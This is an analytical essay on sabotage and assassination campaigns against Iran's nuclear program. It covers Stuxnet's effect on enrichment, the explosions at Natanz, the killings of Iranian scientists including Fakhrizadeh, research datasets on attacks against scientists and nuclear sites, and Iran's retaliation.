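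### What the sum leaves out

Iran may have lost more production to fear of further breakage than to the breakage itself. At the end of January 2010, about 4,800 of its installed centrifuges were not enriching, and at most about a fifth of these can have been the broken ones. If the other 3,800 had worked as well as those in use, they would have made about 120 kilograms a month and doubled the plant's output. The Institute thinks that Iran limited the damage by shutting down many centrifuges, which would mean that caution caused at least some of this lost production. However, most of the idle machines in A28 had probably never held gas, and Iran may just have been slow to start them. Langner's 5,000 centrifuges "in storage" in the summer of 2010 are probably these installed but idle machines. If so, Iran had far fewer true spares than his comparison with Pakistan suggests.

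In November 2010 enrichment stopped across the whole plant. The IAEA's report, reprinted in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2010), records that Iran was feeding no cascades on 16 November and reported 28 back in use on the 22nd. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, wondered whether Stuxnet was responsible. Their institute later suggested that Iran might have been clearing the worm from its computers. At that autumn's rate, six days without enrichment would reduce output by about 26 kilograms. By a simple calculation, the loss of 1,000 centrifuges would take about seven weeks to reduce output by the same amount.

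Broken machines also used up parts that Iran could not easily replace. The tubes of an IR-1 rotor are joined by bellows, thin flexible rings of a very strong alloy called maraging steel. By 2011, according to Albright and Walrond, sanctions had left Iran short of this steel, which sharply limited how many IR-1s it could build. Centrifuges that a well-supplied plant would replace in weeks could therefore be lost permanently. The number of installed machines settled at around 8,000.

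The sabotage may have done its greatest damage by preventing expansion. At the end of 2009 the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Implications for Iran's Ability to Produce Fissile Material for Nuclear Weapons* projected that two more units, A25 and A27, would bring the plant to 14,760 centrifuges. A year later neither unit contained any centrifuges. The missing 5,900 were almost six times as many as the broken ones. The number of working cascades also rose only from 30 in June 2009 to 31 in February 2011, according to the IAEA (2011), after rising by six in the few months before June 2009.

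Not all of this can be attributed to Stuxnet. The steel shortage would have slowed construction anyway, and a plant with thousands of idle centrifuges had little reason to install thousands more. Stuxnet may have been one of several causes of both the shortage and the idleness, but the inspectors' figures don't show how much it contributed to either.

In 2011 Iran needed about 5,860 centrifuges to produce 150 kilograms a month, where 4,820 would have been enough a year before. The effect on output was equivalent to losing another 1,000 centrifuges. Albright and Walrond list several possible reasons: old machines were wearing out, newer ones may have been badly made, and Stuxnet's changes of speed may have shortened the lives of rotors that did not break at once. They consider the data too general to decide between these. The delay to enrichment could therefore have been anywhere from three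 weeks to many months, depending on how much of the stalled growth and poor performance the attack caused.

### The explosions of 2020 and 2021

Later attacks on Iran's centrifuge program were more conspicuous, but there is less public information about what they destroyed. In July 2020 an explosion and fire wrecked about three-fourths of a newly opened centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz, according to Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*. Because the plant assembled new machines, the damage delayed future capacity more than it reduced current output. That September Iran said it was building a replacement hall inside the nearby mountains, which would take much longer to finish than an ordinary building but be much harder to attack.

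The explosion of 11 April 2021 cut the power to the enrichment halls. Iran's atomic energy organization described an incident in the electricity network, and Crisis Group quotes the organization's head as saying that "a number of" machines had gone off the grid and that Iran would replace the damaged ones. The first reports denied any harm to the plant. Zetter's article cites David Albright's view that the attackers were after the centrifuges themselves. A sudden loss of power could break them much as Stuxnet's slowdowns could, especially if they still had gas inside.

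There is no reliable public count of the broken centrifuges. The New York Times quoted intelligence officials who thought Iran would need at least nine months to restore production. If the whole plant stopped for that long, the lost output would be over ten times the simple estimate for Stuxnet. But the nine-month figure came from anonymous officials within hours of the blast, and Iran did not stop enriching. Within a week it began enriching to 60% in a smaller plant on the same site. It also promised to replace the broken IR-1s with more powerful models, and if it did, the repaired halls could have more capacity than before.

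Two months later, in June 2021, an attack, reportedly by a small drone, hit a workshop at Karaj, west of Tehran, that made rotor tubes and bellows. Iran said at first that it had prevented any damage. Inspectors later found that one of their four cameras there was destroyed and another badly damaged. Iran did not let them install new ones for about half a year, and it then moved the work to other sites. The attack may have reduced Iran's production, but without the cameras, nobody outside Iran could check how many centrifuge parts the workshop made in those months.

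## The killing of Iranian scientists from 2007 to 2020

Inspectors could count Iran's centrifuges but had no comparable way to measure the loss of a scientist. Between 2007 and 2020, six people from the nuclear program died in attacks or in disputed circumstances, and a seventh survived a bomb. Jordan and Whitlark's count of ten before June 2025 presumably includes less well-known deaths. Israel acknowledged none of these killings when they happened. The evidence that it was behind most of them comes mainly from unnamed officials and Iranian confessions, and neither is very reliable alone.

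The fullest account is a 2021 New York Times investigation, republished by the NZ Herald. It draws on interviews with American, Israeli and Iranian officials, two of whom knew how the last killing was planned. According to the investigation, Israel's government ordered the Mossad in 2004 to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons, and the agency then targeted both Iran's enrichment plants and its nuclear experts.

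### A disputed death in 2007

Ardeshir Hosseinpour, a specialist in electromagnetism, taught at Shiraz University and worked at the nuclear center in Isfahan, where Iran turns uranium into the gas that centrifuges need. He died on 15 January 2007. The first Iranian reports blamed fumes from a faulty gas fire. They came out six days after his death, according to Tobey (2020), and the delay made people outside Iran suspicious.

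Stratfor, a private American intelligence company, claimed within weeks that the Mossad had poisoned Hosseinpour with radiation, citing sources close to Israeli intelligence. Iranian officials denied this at the time, although TRT World, a Turkish state broadcaster, reports that Iranian intelligence was convinced of Israel's guilt. In 2014 Hosseinpour's sister accused Iran's Revolutionary Guards, the military force that answers to the supreme leader, of killing him for refusing to work on weapons. She said his widow had told her this.

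The Times lists him as the first victim of the Israeli campaign but reports only that someone poisoned him. That makes an Israeli killing more likely than not, though an accident remains possible. Nobody seems to have said publicly who took over his work, but the Isfahan plant kept making the gas.

### The attacks of 2010 to 2012

Massoud Ali-Mohammadi, 50, was a professor at the University of Tehran who worked on particle physics and quantum field theory, subjects with little direct use in building a bomb. TRT World reports that he worked in a nuclear research program tied to the Revolutionary Guards. On 12 January 2010, a remotely detonated bomb on a parked motorcycle killed him outside his home as he left for work. Opposition sources in Iran accused the government of killing him because he had supported them. But according to Tobey, the head of Iran's atomic agency listed him among "our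 scientists and experts" in a 2011 speech to the IAEA. That suggests he had some part in the program, though a government also has reasons to claim a man it has declared a martyr as one of its scientists.

In January 2011 Iran announced that it had arrested ten Iranians over the killing. One of them, Majid Jamali Fashi, said on state television that the Mossad had trained him near Tel Aviv. A court sentenced him to death that August, according to a U.S. Institute of Peace timeline, and Iran hanged him in May 2012. A televised confession from an Iranian prisoner is poor evidence, but Western intelligence officials told Time that this one was genuine.

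According to the Times, Fashi's capture led the Mossad to adopt simpler methods. Men on motorcycles pulled up beside the target's car in Tehran traffic, shot him through the window or stuck a magnetic bomb to the door, and rode off. They first did this in November 2010, two months before Iran announced any arrests. If the Times has the reason right, the Mossad must have learned of the arrests before the public did. The earlier plot had also been extremely complicated to plan, which might alone explain the change.

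On the morning of 29 November 2010, the attackers targeted two men. Majid Shahriari, 43, taught nuclear engineering at Shahid Beheshti University in Tehran. He specialized in neutron transport, the calculation of how neutrons travel through a material, which engineers need for both reactors and bombs. Salehi, then head of the atomic agency, said that Shahriari had been involved in one of the country's biggest nuclear projects but did not say which one. The bomb killed Shahriari in his car and wounded his wife. According to USIP, Iranian media reported that motorcyclists had attached the bomb in traffic, while a Western intelligence expert thought that someone had planted it earlier and detonated it remotely.

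The second attack that day supports the Iranian version. Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani, a physicist at the same university, heard something hit his car, looked back and saw a motorcycle. He stopped at once and told his wife to get out. The bomb injured them both, but they survived.

Early in 2011 Iran made Abbasi head of its atomic agency and a vice president. In the speech to the IAEA that Tobey describes, given that September, he complained that sanctions documents had listed scientists' names and addresses. He demanded that the IAEA "clear its name", though he offered no evidence that it had helped the killers. While he ran Iran's atomic agency, the country began enriching uranium at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain. Iran had planned the plant before he took over, so it may well have opened without him. But the failed attack left the program with a leader who had a personal grievance against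 the inspectors. Israel killed him in June 2025.

Darioush Rezaeinejad, 35, was a doctoral student in electrical engineering who also worked at a national security research center. On 23 July 2011 gunmen on motorcycles shot him outside his home, just after he and his wife had fetched their daughter from kindergarten. They also wounded his wife, who had run after them. The first reports misidentified him as Darioush Rezaei, a physicist and expert on neutrons. A commentary for FDD, a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on Iran, raised the possibility that the killers had also mixed up the two names.

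Rezaeinejad probably had a role in Iran's nuclear program. He was reportedly working on high-voltage switches, which a bomb needs to set off its detonators. TRT World reports that Iranian officials denied he had any nuclear role, but according to Tobey, the head of the nuclear program later confirmed one. The confirmation is stronger evidence than the denial because it was more awkward for an Iranian official to say.

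In November 2011 an explosion at a missile base outside Tehran killed General Hassan Moqqadam, a leading figure in Iran's long-range missile program, and at least 16 others. Iran called it an accident. A Western intelligence source blamed the Mossad in TIME's *An Assassination or an Accident?*, and the Times later reported that Israeli agents had caused the explosion. Sabotage and an accident are both possible, since missile fuel is dangerous to handle.

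The last attack of this series came on 11 January 2012, nearly two years after Ali-Mohammadi's death, when a magnetic bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, 32, and his driver on the morning commute. Ahmadi Roshan was a chemical engineer who supervised a department at Natanz, but FDD describes his job as purchasing and says that administrators like him are "a dime a dozen". This may underrate him, because someone who knows which smugglers and front companies can deliver may be harder to replace than an ordinary manager. But purchasing for the plant evidently continued, since the IAEA counted more than 15,000 IR-1 centrifuges there in August 2013, up from around 8,000 in 2011.

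### Who carried them out

Two days after Ahmadi Roshan's death, Time cited Western intelligence sources who said the Mossad had trained and paid the killers, The Jerusalem Post reported. In February NBC News reported that a senior adviser to Iran's supreme leader had told the network the Mossad was working through the People's Mujahedeen of Iran, or MEK, an exiled opposition group that the United States then listed as a terrorist organization. Two senior US officials confirmed his account, according to The Jerusalem Post's *'Israel aiding terror group to kill Iran scientists'*. The MEK called the charge "absolutely false", and a senior State Department official later denied that the group was involved.

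Dan Raviv, co-author of a history of Israeli intelligence, gives a different account in CBS News' *U.S. pushing Israel to stop assassinating Iranian nuclear scientists*. He says the killers were Israelis who worked from long-established safe houses in Iran and were never caught, and that the people Iran executed were at most their Iranian helpers. The reports disagree about who rode the motorcycles, but all name the Mossad as the sponsor. They may not be independent, because few Western officials talk to reporters about this subject, and those who do often know one another's sources.

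The American role is less clear. After Ahmadi Roshan's death, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton categorically denied that the United States was involved in any violence inside Iran. US officials told NBC that the Obama administration knew about the campaign but was not involved, according to The Hill's *Israel teams with Iranian terror group in assassinations*. Responsible Statecraft (2020), a magazine critical of US intervention abroad, argues that the evidence points to American knowledge and "perhaps" cooperation. The public record supports the claim of knowledge much better than the claim of cooperation.

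Iran's trials provide little evidence about who carried out the attacks. In 2012 Iran announced 14 more arrests, and state television broadcast a half-hour film in which 12 suspects confessed to the attacks of the previous two years. The government later cleared one of them, Maziyar Ebrahimi, who told the BBC that interrogators had tortured him until he confessed. Western officials told Time that Iran had broken up two Mossad-backed spy rings, so some of the prisoners were probably guilty, but outsiders cannot tell which ones. In 2017 a court sentenced Ahmadreza Djalali, a Swedish-Iranian doctor, to death for allegedly helping Israel find Ali-Mohammadi and Shahriari. He denies it and says Iran is punishing him because he refused to spy for it in Europe.

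### The pause after 2012

The killings then stopped for almost nine years. According to the Times, Israel suspended both sabotage and assassinations in 2012, when the United States began the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement. Raviv reported in March 2014 that the Obama administration had given Israel "more than a hint" to stop. He added that Mossad officials thought the campaign had become too dangerous and did not want Iran to capture and hang their best people. By then, he wrote, Netanyahu had told the agency to look instead for signs that Iran was cheating on the interim agreement of November 2013.

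The danger to agents best fits the timing of the halt, since Fashi's execution and the new arrests came within months of the last killing, before the talks had produced anything. American pressure better explains why the killings did not resume once the danger had eased. Israel may also have been short of easy targets, because by 2012 Iran was giving its scientists bodyguards. Harder targets remained. Fakhrizadeh had been at the top of Israel's list since 2007, and Israel killed at least 14 other scientists in June 2025.

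### The stolen archive

In January 2018 Mossad agents broke into a warehouse in southern Tehran and took files from the AMAD plan, Iran's nuclear weapons program before 2003. Netanyahu presented the files on television that April and said they comprised 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on discs. He argued that the documents proved Iran still had a weapons program, though most of them were at least 15 years old. He also named Mohsen Fakhrizadeh as the head of AMAD and told his audience to remember the name.

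Israel was targeting Fakhrizadeh years before it obtained the archive, which writers often treat as the source of its knowledge about whom to kill. The UN Security Council had sanctioned him more than ten years before Israel obtained the archive, after Iran refused to let inspectors interview him. In 2008 Prime Minister Ehud Olmert played President Bush a recording in which, according to three people who heard it, Fakhrizadeh talked about his work on a warhead. In 2009 a team was waiting to kill him in Tehran when the Mossad called off the operation because it suspected an ambush. According to StratNews Global, the Israeli journalist Yossi Melman also spoke of an earlier failed attempt, and he may have meant this one.

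The archive could still have helped, mainly in finding Fakhrizadeh's less famous colleagues, since old project files show who worked on which component and who reported to whom. The files would be a poorer guide to who still mattered because, as Tobey points out, an attacker has to predict whose skills the program will need next.

### How the Mossad killed Fakhrizadeh

Fakhrizadeh was a brigadier general in the Revolutionary Guards with a doctorate in nuclear physics. After Iran closed AMAD in 2003, he kept many of its people together, and he later ran a defense ministry research organization known by its Persian initials, SPND. The Mossad believed that he had broken the bomb project into parts and scattered them among other programs and agencies. He also bought goods that sanctions prohibited, and a former adviser to Iran's foreign ministry told the Times that his buying network stretched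 from Latin America to North Korea.

President Trump had withdrawn the US from the nuclear agreement in May 2018, so the negotiations no longer held Israel back. In late February 2020 Yossi Cohen, the head of the Mossad, took a list of possible operations to Washington. American officials backed the plan to kill Fakhrizadeh, according to someone at the meeting. Iran's mild response to the US drone strike that killed General Qassem Soleimani in January had encouraged both governments. Israel also wanted to act before Joe Biden could take office and return to the agreement.

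Fakhrizadeh now traveled in armed convoys of four to seven vehicles that changed their routes and times, which ruled out an attack by motorcycle. The planners considered stopping the convoy with a bomb and using snipers, but they expected a gun battle with many casualties. They settled on a machine gun that someone outside Iran could fire by satellite. With its robotic mount and other equipment, it weighed about a ton, so agents smuggled it into Iran in small pieces and reassembled it. They fitted it into the bed of a blue pickup, a common model in Iran, along with cameras and explosives to destroy the evidence.

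The main technical problem was the delay of about 1.6 seconds, not counting the sniper's reactions, as camera images traveled to him and his commands traveled to the gun. A car traveling at 30 kilometers an hour covers some 13 meters in that time. Each shot would also shake the truck and spoil the aim of the next. The operators relied on software to correct for the delay, the recoil and the car's speed.

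On 27 November 2020 Fakhrizadeh set out for his country house in Absard, east of Tehran. His guards had warned him of a threat and asked him not to travel. He went anyway, driving an unarmored car with his wife beside him. About 1.2 kilometers before the pickup, where the convoy had to make a U-turn, a camera in a car that appeared to have broken down let the operators confirm who was driving. The lead car then went ahead to check the house, which left him exposed.

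The gun fired as Fakhrizadeh slowed for a speed bump. After the second burst he got out and crouched behind the open door, where more bullets hit him in the spine. The sniper, operating the gun from more than 1,600 kilometers away, fired 15 rounds in less than a minute, and none hit Fakhrizadeh's wife. Explosives meant to destroy the gun then threw it into the air and ruined it, but left it intact enough for Iranian investigators to identify.

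Iran's first reports of Fakhrizadeh's killing variously said that a truck had blown up, that five or six gunmen had jumped from a car, or that as many as a dozen attackers had fought the bodyguards. Some said that guards had killed or arrested several attackers. Days later Iranian news organizations reported that there had been no gunmen. On 7 December the deputy commander of the Revolutionary Guards, Ali Fadavi, said that a satellite-controlled system had zoomed in on Fakhrizadeh's face, according to EA WorldView. Many Iranians laughed at this as an excuse for the guards' failure, and a foreign weapons analyst dismissed it as buzzwords.

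Then the Times reported that the gun was real, but that a person identified the target and fired. It did not confirm the facial recognition. The story still calls for some caution, because a sophisticated weapon makes the Israeli officials who described it look good and gives the Iranians who failed to stop it an excuse. But the two sides agree on the main point, and neither gains much by repeating the other's account. In June 2021 Cohen, by then retired, came close to admitting responsibility in a television interview.

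### What the planners hoped for and what they got

Raviv writes that the purpose of the killings up to 2012 was to slow the program and deter educated Iranians from joining it. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, told Bergman that the killings worked better than any other method against Iran's program and delayed it by years. He pointed to lost experience, to scientists who left because they were afraid, and to the time Iran spent hunting for spies, screening equipment and guarding its staff. But Hayden left the CIA in early 2009, when Hosseinpour was the only one of the scientists who had died, so he did not see the later results from inside the agency.

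Iran probably did not lose much expertise before 2020. The five men who died between 2007 and 2012 were about 41 on average, and the two youngest had had little time to develop skills that come only with practice. By contrast, the scientists Israel killed in 2025 averaged 60, according to Irregular Warfare Initiative's *We'll Go No More Enriching*, a 2026 commentary that favors more such pressure on Iran. Even this commentary says that the earlier losses "disrupted but did not cripple" the program. The attackers seem to have killed the people they could reach, not necessarily those who mattered most.

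Fakhrizadeh differed from the other scientists killed because he knew how the parts of the old bomb project fitted together. EA WorldView reported a claim by unnamed Israeli analysts that his death had lengthened the time Iran would need for a weapon from three and a half months to two years. The first figure resembles estimates from that time of how long Iran needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, which his death did not change. Iran was enriching uranium to 60% less than five months after he was killed. If the two years also include weaponization, the claim compares two different things.

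The Washington Post reported that his death would have little effect on the program as it then stood, which seems right for enrichment. Any effect on weaponization is harder to see, because Iran was apparently not building a device at the time. If it had decided to build one, his absence might have been a serious setback. SPND continued under a new head, Hossein Jabal Amelian, who died in the strikes of February 2026.

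There is some evidence that the killings frightened scientists, but there are no figures for resignations or recruitment. A Canadian newspaper reported in 2012 that the killings had made it harder to find people for national security research. Iranian leaders, who had reason to deny this, claimed the opposite and praised the dead as martyrs. Fakhrizadeh said "Let them kill" in a recording that Mehr News, a conservative Iranian outlet, published in November 2020. He had received so many warnings that he no longer took them seriously. Years of threats may therefore have made him easier to kill without making him less willing to work.

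After Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was killed in 2020, Iran's intelligence ministry and the Revolutionary Guards blamed each other. A former senior Iranian intelligence official had heard that Israel had an informant among the bodyguards, who knew of last-minute changes to the route. The intelligence minister said that a member of the armed forces had planned the attack. Such distrust probably makes security agencies worse at protecting people, which may have helped Israel later.

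In December 2024, four years after the killing, Iran's judiciary said that a court had sentenced three men to death for smuggling in equipment that the killers had used. The charge fits the Times's description of a gun that arrived in pieces, but it may not be independent evidence, because the prosecutors could have read the Times's account by then.

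## What the data sets say about targeting scientists

Researchers can't know how a weapons program would have fared if a killed scientist had lived, but they can compare many cases. Political scientists Jordan and Whitlark compiled the main collection of data on attacks on scientists and are turning it into a book.

### Nearly 100 cases, broadly defined

The nearly 100 cases involve at least four attacking states. The United States and Israel allegedly carried out the most attacks, and Britain and the Soviet Union also took part. The victims worked for nine national nuclear programs. Since 1950, attackers have most often targeted scientists working for Egypt, Iran and Iraq.

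Jordan and Whitlark count captures, threats and injuries as well as killings, as long as the attacker was trying to keep an adversary from getting weapons of mass destruction. The data therefore start with the race between Allied and Soviet forces to seize German scientists, partly so that the scientists could help build the captors' own bombs. Those captures are weak evidence about how to slow a rival, since Germany was losing the war and had no prospect of a bomb. The Egyptian cases are also weak evidence about delaying a bomb, because the Germans whom Israel attacked there were building rockets.

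Whitlark presented a smaller count in 2022, in a talk that the Notre Dame International Security Center posted as *Targeting the Talent*. The center's summary says that she identified 48 cases and quotes her calling them killings. Adding the 14 or more scientists whom Israel killed in June 2025 brings the total only to about 62. The remaining cases in the larger count are presumably captures, threats and injuries, or killings that the two found later, but neither the summary nor their 2025 article explains the difference. Even the 48 may not all have been deaths, because the project's title in 2022 already referred to "killing or capturing" scientists.

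They conclude that removing expertise may delay a program, but that targeting scientists is unlikely to end one by itself and could make a government want the bomb more. They published this in a short article for general readers six days after Israel's first strikes in June 2025. The article doesn't list the cases or measure the delay. Jordan's CV, updated in February 2026, still lists the study as a work in progress, after conference papers in 2022, 2023 and 2025. Other researchers can't check the result until the data are published.

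The conclusion is cautious enough to hold even if the data contain many errors. Egypt's rocket program comes closest to a counterexample, but job offers from West Germany probably had more effect there than the bomb attacks. The claim that killings increase a government's desire for nuclear weapons needs much better evidence, because testing it requires knowing how much the government wanted them before.

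### Attacks on nuclear sites

The nearest comparison is with attacks on nuclear facilities, which the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied in two articles. In the first, published in 2010, they asked when states attack. They collected every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear sites of a country without nuclear weapons. If a cabinet-level official privately advocated a strike, they counted that as serious consideration.

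Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistical model linked three conditions to a higher chance of attack or serious planning: earlier violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the country seeking the bomb, and opposed foreign policy interests. In the working version of the study, they report that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seemed to deter attackers.

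In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the data and code of Fuhrmann and Kreps and got the same estimate for violent conflict, a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. A coefficient of zero would mean that past violence made no difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so past violence almost certainly matters in the model, but how much is very uncertain. The rerun confirmed the calculation but did not check whether the list of cases was right.

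Some of those cases don't fit well with the finding about condemnation. Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that India dropped a plan to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because officials expected international condemnation. He also lists military costs among the reasons the United States did not bomb China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s, when President Kennedy's options included sending Taiwanese saboteurs into China. Such concerns may do little to predict which programs a rival considers attacking but still determine whether it goes ahead.

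The second article, *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann 2011), compares the results of peacetime and wartime attacks, using 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. It found that peacetime attacks delayed programs only modestly. Wartime attacks did less, because attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. The attacks that caused delay came long before the target was close to a bomb, which is also when an attacker has the weakest legal case.

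*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012) shows that the peacetime result rests on just two attacks, both by Israel. The first was the 1981 raid on Osirak, which Braut-Hegghammer thinks set off a more serious Iraqi weapons program. The second was the 2007 raid on al-Kibar, a Syrian reactor that had not yet started running. Syria bulldozed the ruins, and civil war broke out four years later, so nobody can say how long the raid alone would have held the country back.

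In the same 2012 article, they doubted that bombing Iran would achieve much, partly because Iran had enough trained people to rebuild destroyed plants fairly quickly. Anyone who accepts that has a reason to attack the people as well as the plants. Israel did both at once in June 2025, a combination that Jordan and Whitlark call atypical.

Fuhrmann and Kreps also thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press suggested, because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. Their forecast held for 13 years. But the two countries openly attacked each other's territory in 2024, so the June 2025 war fits their explanation of why states attack better than it fits their forecast.

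### Why the counts mislead

There are nearly 100 cases, but a study of delay can compare only nine programs, because scientists in the same program share its outcome. Those programs span eight decades and very different governments. If the data include all the Iranian deaths up to June 2025, about a quarter of the cases come from one program.

Successful threats are probably missing from the data sets. A scientist who gets an anonymous call and takes another job, the best possible outcome for the attacker, may never tell anyone. The threats on record are mostly those that somebody reported or defied. Threats are also hard to count. Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* reports that warnings on social media accompanied the recent killings in Iran and threatened death to any scientist who resumed weapons work. A researcher could record these warnings as one case or as several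 thousand.

Deaths of unclear cause raise the opposite problem, because a researcher who includes every suspicious death will also pick up coincidences. Whether Hosseinpour's death in 2007 belongs in the data depends on whether one believes Stratfor, his sister or the first Iranian reports. *Dead and Missing U.S. Scientists*, by the private intelligence firm Grey Dynamics, examines a recent theory that someone is killing American scientists. It finds that most of the scientists worked in unrelated fields, with differing access to secrets, and that ordinary explanations fit the individual cases better. The theory had nevertheless spread from fringe websites to politicians and prompted a federal investigation.

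Attackers also rarely use one tool at a time. Iranian scientists were killed in the same years that Stuxnet broke centrifuges and sanctions cut off the steel needed to replace them. *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation*, a paper from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, notes that many see such measures as a way to gain time for other kinds of pressure. If they do serve that purpose, a killing that worked as intended would appear in the record as a success for sanctions or diplomacy. Some would credit the killings of 2010 to 2012 with helping to bring about the 2015 nuclear agreement, others would say they nearly prevented it, and counting cases can't settle the disagreement.

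The hardest problem in measuring the effect of killing scientists is that attackers choose their targets. Research summarized by the Rising Powers Initiative found that states are more likely to be attacked as they get closer to the bomb. Even if killing scientists had no effect, the programs that lost scientists would still tend to reach the bomb sooner than the others, because they were closer when the killings began. The killings would then appear to have backfired.

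The bias could also run the other way. Fuhrmann points out that attackers weigh their chances of success, and that Iraq and Syria each depended on a single main facility when Israel struck. If attackers pick fragile programs, their attacks will seem more effective than they are. Nobody knows which bias is larger for attacks on scientists.

Comparing attacks that killed with attacks that narrowly failed would avoid some of this, since luck often separates the two. In November 2010, one bomb killed Shahriari and another wounded Abbasi, who went on to run Iran's atomic agency. A few dozen such pairs might show what effect a death has beyond that of the attempt itself. Only a handful of near misses are publicly known, including the 1963 attempt on the German engineer Kleinwächter.

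### What a program loses when a scientist dies

The case for killing scientists depends on what kind of knowledge a bomb requires. Some of it is tacit, meaning that people acquire it through practice and can't fully write it down. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing nuclear weapons relies heavily on such knowledge. They concluded that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, later designers would partly have to reinvent the bomb. On this view, losing a few experienced people could set a program back years. But if the knowledge is instead in files and textbooks, a program needs only competent people to read them.

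American policy has leaned towards the first view. The Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise* describes US programs meant to give weapons scientists fewer opportunities and incentives to spread their skills, and American worries about such experts in Iraq, Libya and Pakistan. These worries make most sense if scientists have knowledge that documents don't contain, though scientists can also take documents with them.

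An American experiment of the 1960s supports the second view. The Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources, and in about three years they produced a credible design. But they did not have to build it, and tacit skill may matter more in building a bomb than in designing one. Tobey argues that making a crude bomb now depends more on engineering than on science, and that the technicians who run the machines may be the hardest to do without.

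If he is right, attackers may have been choosing the wrong people. Those killed in Iran between 2010 and 2012 included two professors, a doctoral student and a purchasing manager. Intelligence agencies find scientists partly through publications and sanctions lists, so they are likely to find people whose knowledge is already on paper. They are less likely to find a machinist who can shape a uranium core without cracking it and who has no reason to publish.

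Iran also kept extensive records, as the archive that Israel took in 2018 shows. Al Majalla reports that in June 2025 Israel struck two universities and a building that may have held a copy of the archive in its basement. If the archive was the target, Israel's planners did not think killing the scientists would be enough.

Even supporters of the killings accept that Iran will keep its general knowledge of physics. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative commentary, the combined knowledge specific to Iran's weapons work is harder to restore in the near term. Lamson, a former CIA analyst, told Fox News that Iran will find replacements, but that the experience of the dead will be hard to replace and fear may make their successors less willing to work on a weapon.

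It also matters how many people share a skill. If three engineers can do a delicate job, a program can lose two of them and continue, perhaps slowly, but losing the third stops the work. Killings spread over years, like those of 2010 to 2012, give the survivors time to train replacements. In June 2025, Israel killed more than three times as many scientists within days. If the skills were largely tacit, the later attack should have done damage far out of proportion to the number killed, and the earlier killings are a poor guide to its effect. But the men who died in 2025 were much older. Many would have retired within a few years, so Iran already had good reason to pass on what they knew.

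### Tobey's weighing of benefits and costs

Tobey, who had run nonproliferation programs at the US Energy Department, weighed the arguments in 2012. He thought killings, besides offering delay and deniability, might frighten others away from a program and would carry less risk of retaliation than an air raid. They would also probably do less lasting damage than a raid.

He did not believe they could stop a program. Bomb projects involve hundreds of key people, and a country with enough scientists to attempt one can surely survive losing several. He wrote that even General Groves was very likely replaceable. This is mostly compatible with Wellerstein's view of Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence, despite the apparent contradiction, since a project can lose months and still succeed.

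Tobey put the difficulty of choosing the right person first among the costs. Even well-informed people get this wrong. In December 1943 the physicist Niels Bohr convinced Groves that Germany was working on a bomb by showing him a sketch from Heisenberg. Oppenheimer assured Groves that the sketch showed no workable weapon, and it was probably of a reactor. Several Manhattan Project scientists had studied with Heisenberg but still tended to overrate his part in the German program. An intelligence agency outside a closed program will usually know less than they did.

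Killings also make it harder to learn about the program afterwards. Nuclear inspectors need to know who does what and to interview them, but a government whose scientists are being killed has a reason, or at least an excuse, to withhold their names. The surviving scientists also become more secretive. The attacker may then be unable to tell whether the killings worked or whether the program is closer to a bomb than before. Tobey inferred that a state that kills scientists must care more about slowing the program immediately than about knowing how far it has progressed. He also expected killings to damage negotiations and perhaps provoke revenge.

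He concluded that a prudent state would consider killing scientists only if it had solid evidence of a secret weapons program, the program belonged to an enemy that threatened its existence, and diplomacy had no credible chance. He took the killings in Iran as a sign of how dangerous somebody thought the program was, but did not say whether they met his conditions. The killings of 2010 to 2012 probably did not meet them, because American and Israeli intelligence disagreed about whether Iran still had a weapons program, and the talks that began soon afterwards produced an agreement in 2015.

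## How Iran answered sabotage and killings before 2025

Iran answered the covert campaign by bombing Israelis abroad, launching cyberattacks, and enriching uranium to higher levels while letting inspectors see less. In the same years it also had disputes with Saudi Arabia, over sanctions, and over the killing of an ally in Hezbollah, and any of these could explain an event that followed an act of sabotage. Dates help identify the responses, because a plot that began before the supposed provocation cannot be a reply to it, while a step that Iran had long refused to take and then took within days of the provocation probably is.

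| Action against Iran | What followed | Did the action cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Killings of scientists, 2010 | Attacks on Israeli diplomats, February 2012 | Probably, along with an older motive |
| Malware erases oil ministry data, April 2012 | Shamoon erases Saudi Aramco's data, August 2012 | It suggested the method; the motive is unclear |
| Stuxnet, exposed in 2010 | Attacks on US banks, 2011–13 | In part; sanctions may have mattered as much |
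| Killing of Fakhrizadeh, 27 November 2020 | Law of 2 December; 20% enrichment on 4 January 2021 | It hastened both; the US exit from the 2015 deal came first |
| Explosion at Natanz, 11 April 2021 | 60% enrichment on 17 April | Almost certainly |

### Bombs against Israelis abroad

On 13 February 2012 a motorcyclist in New Delhi stuck a magnetic bomb to an Israeli embassy car and wounded a diplomat's wife. The same day, police in Tbilisi, Georgia, defused a bomb on another Israeli embassy car. A day later explosives went off in a Bangkok house that Iranians had rented, and Thai officials concluded that the men had planned to attack Israeli diplomats.

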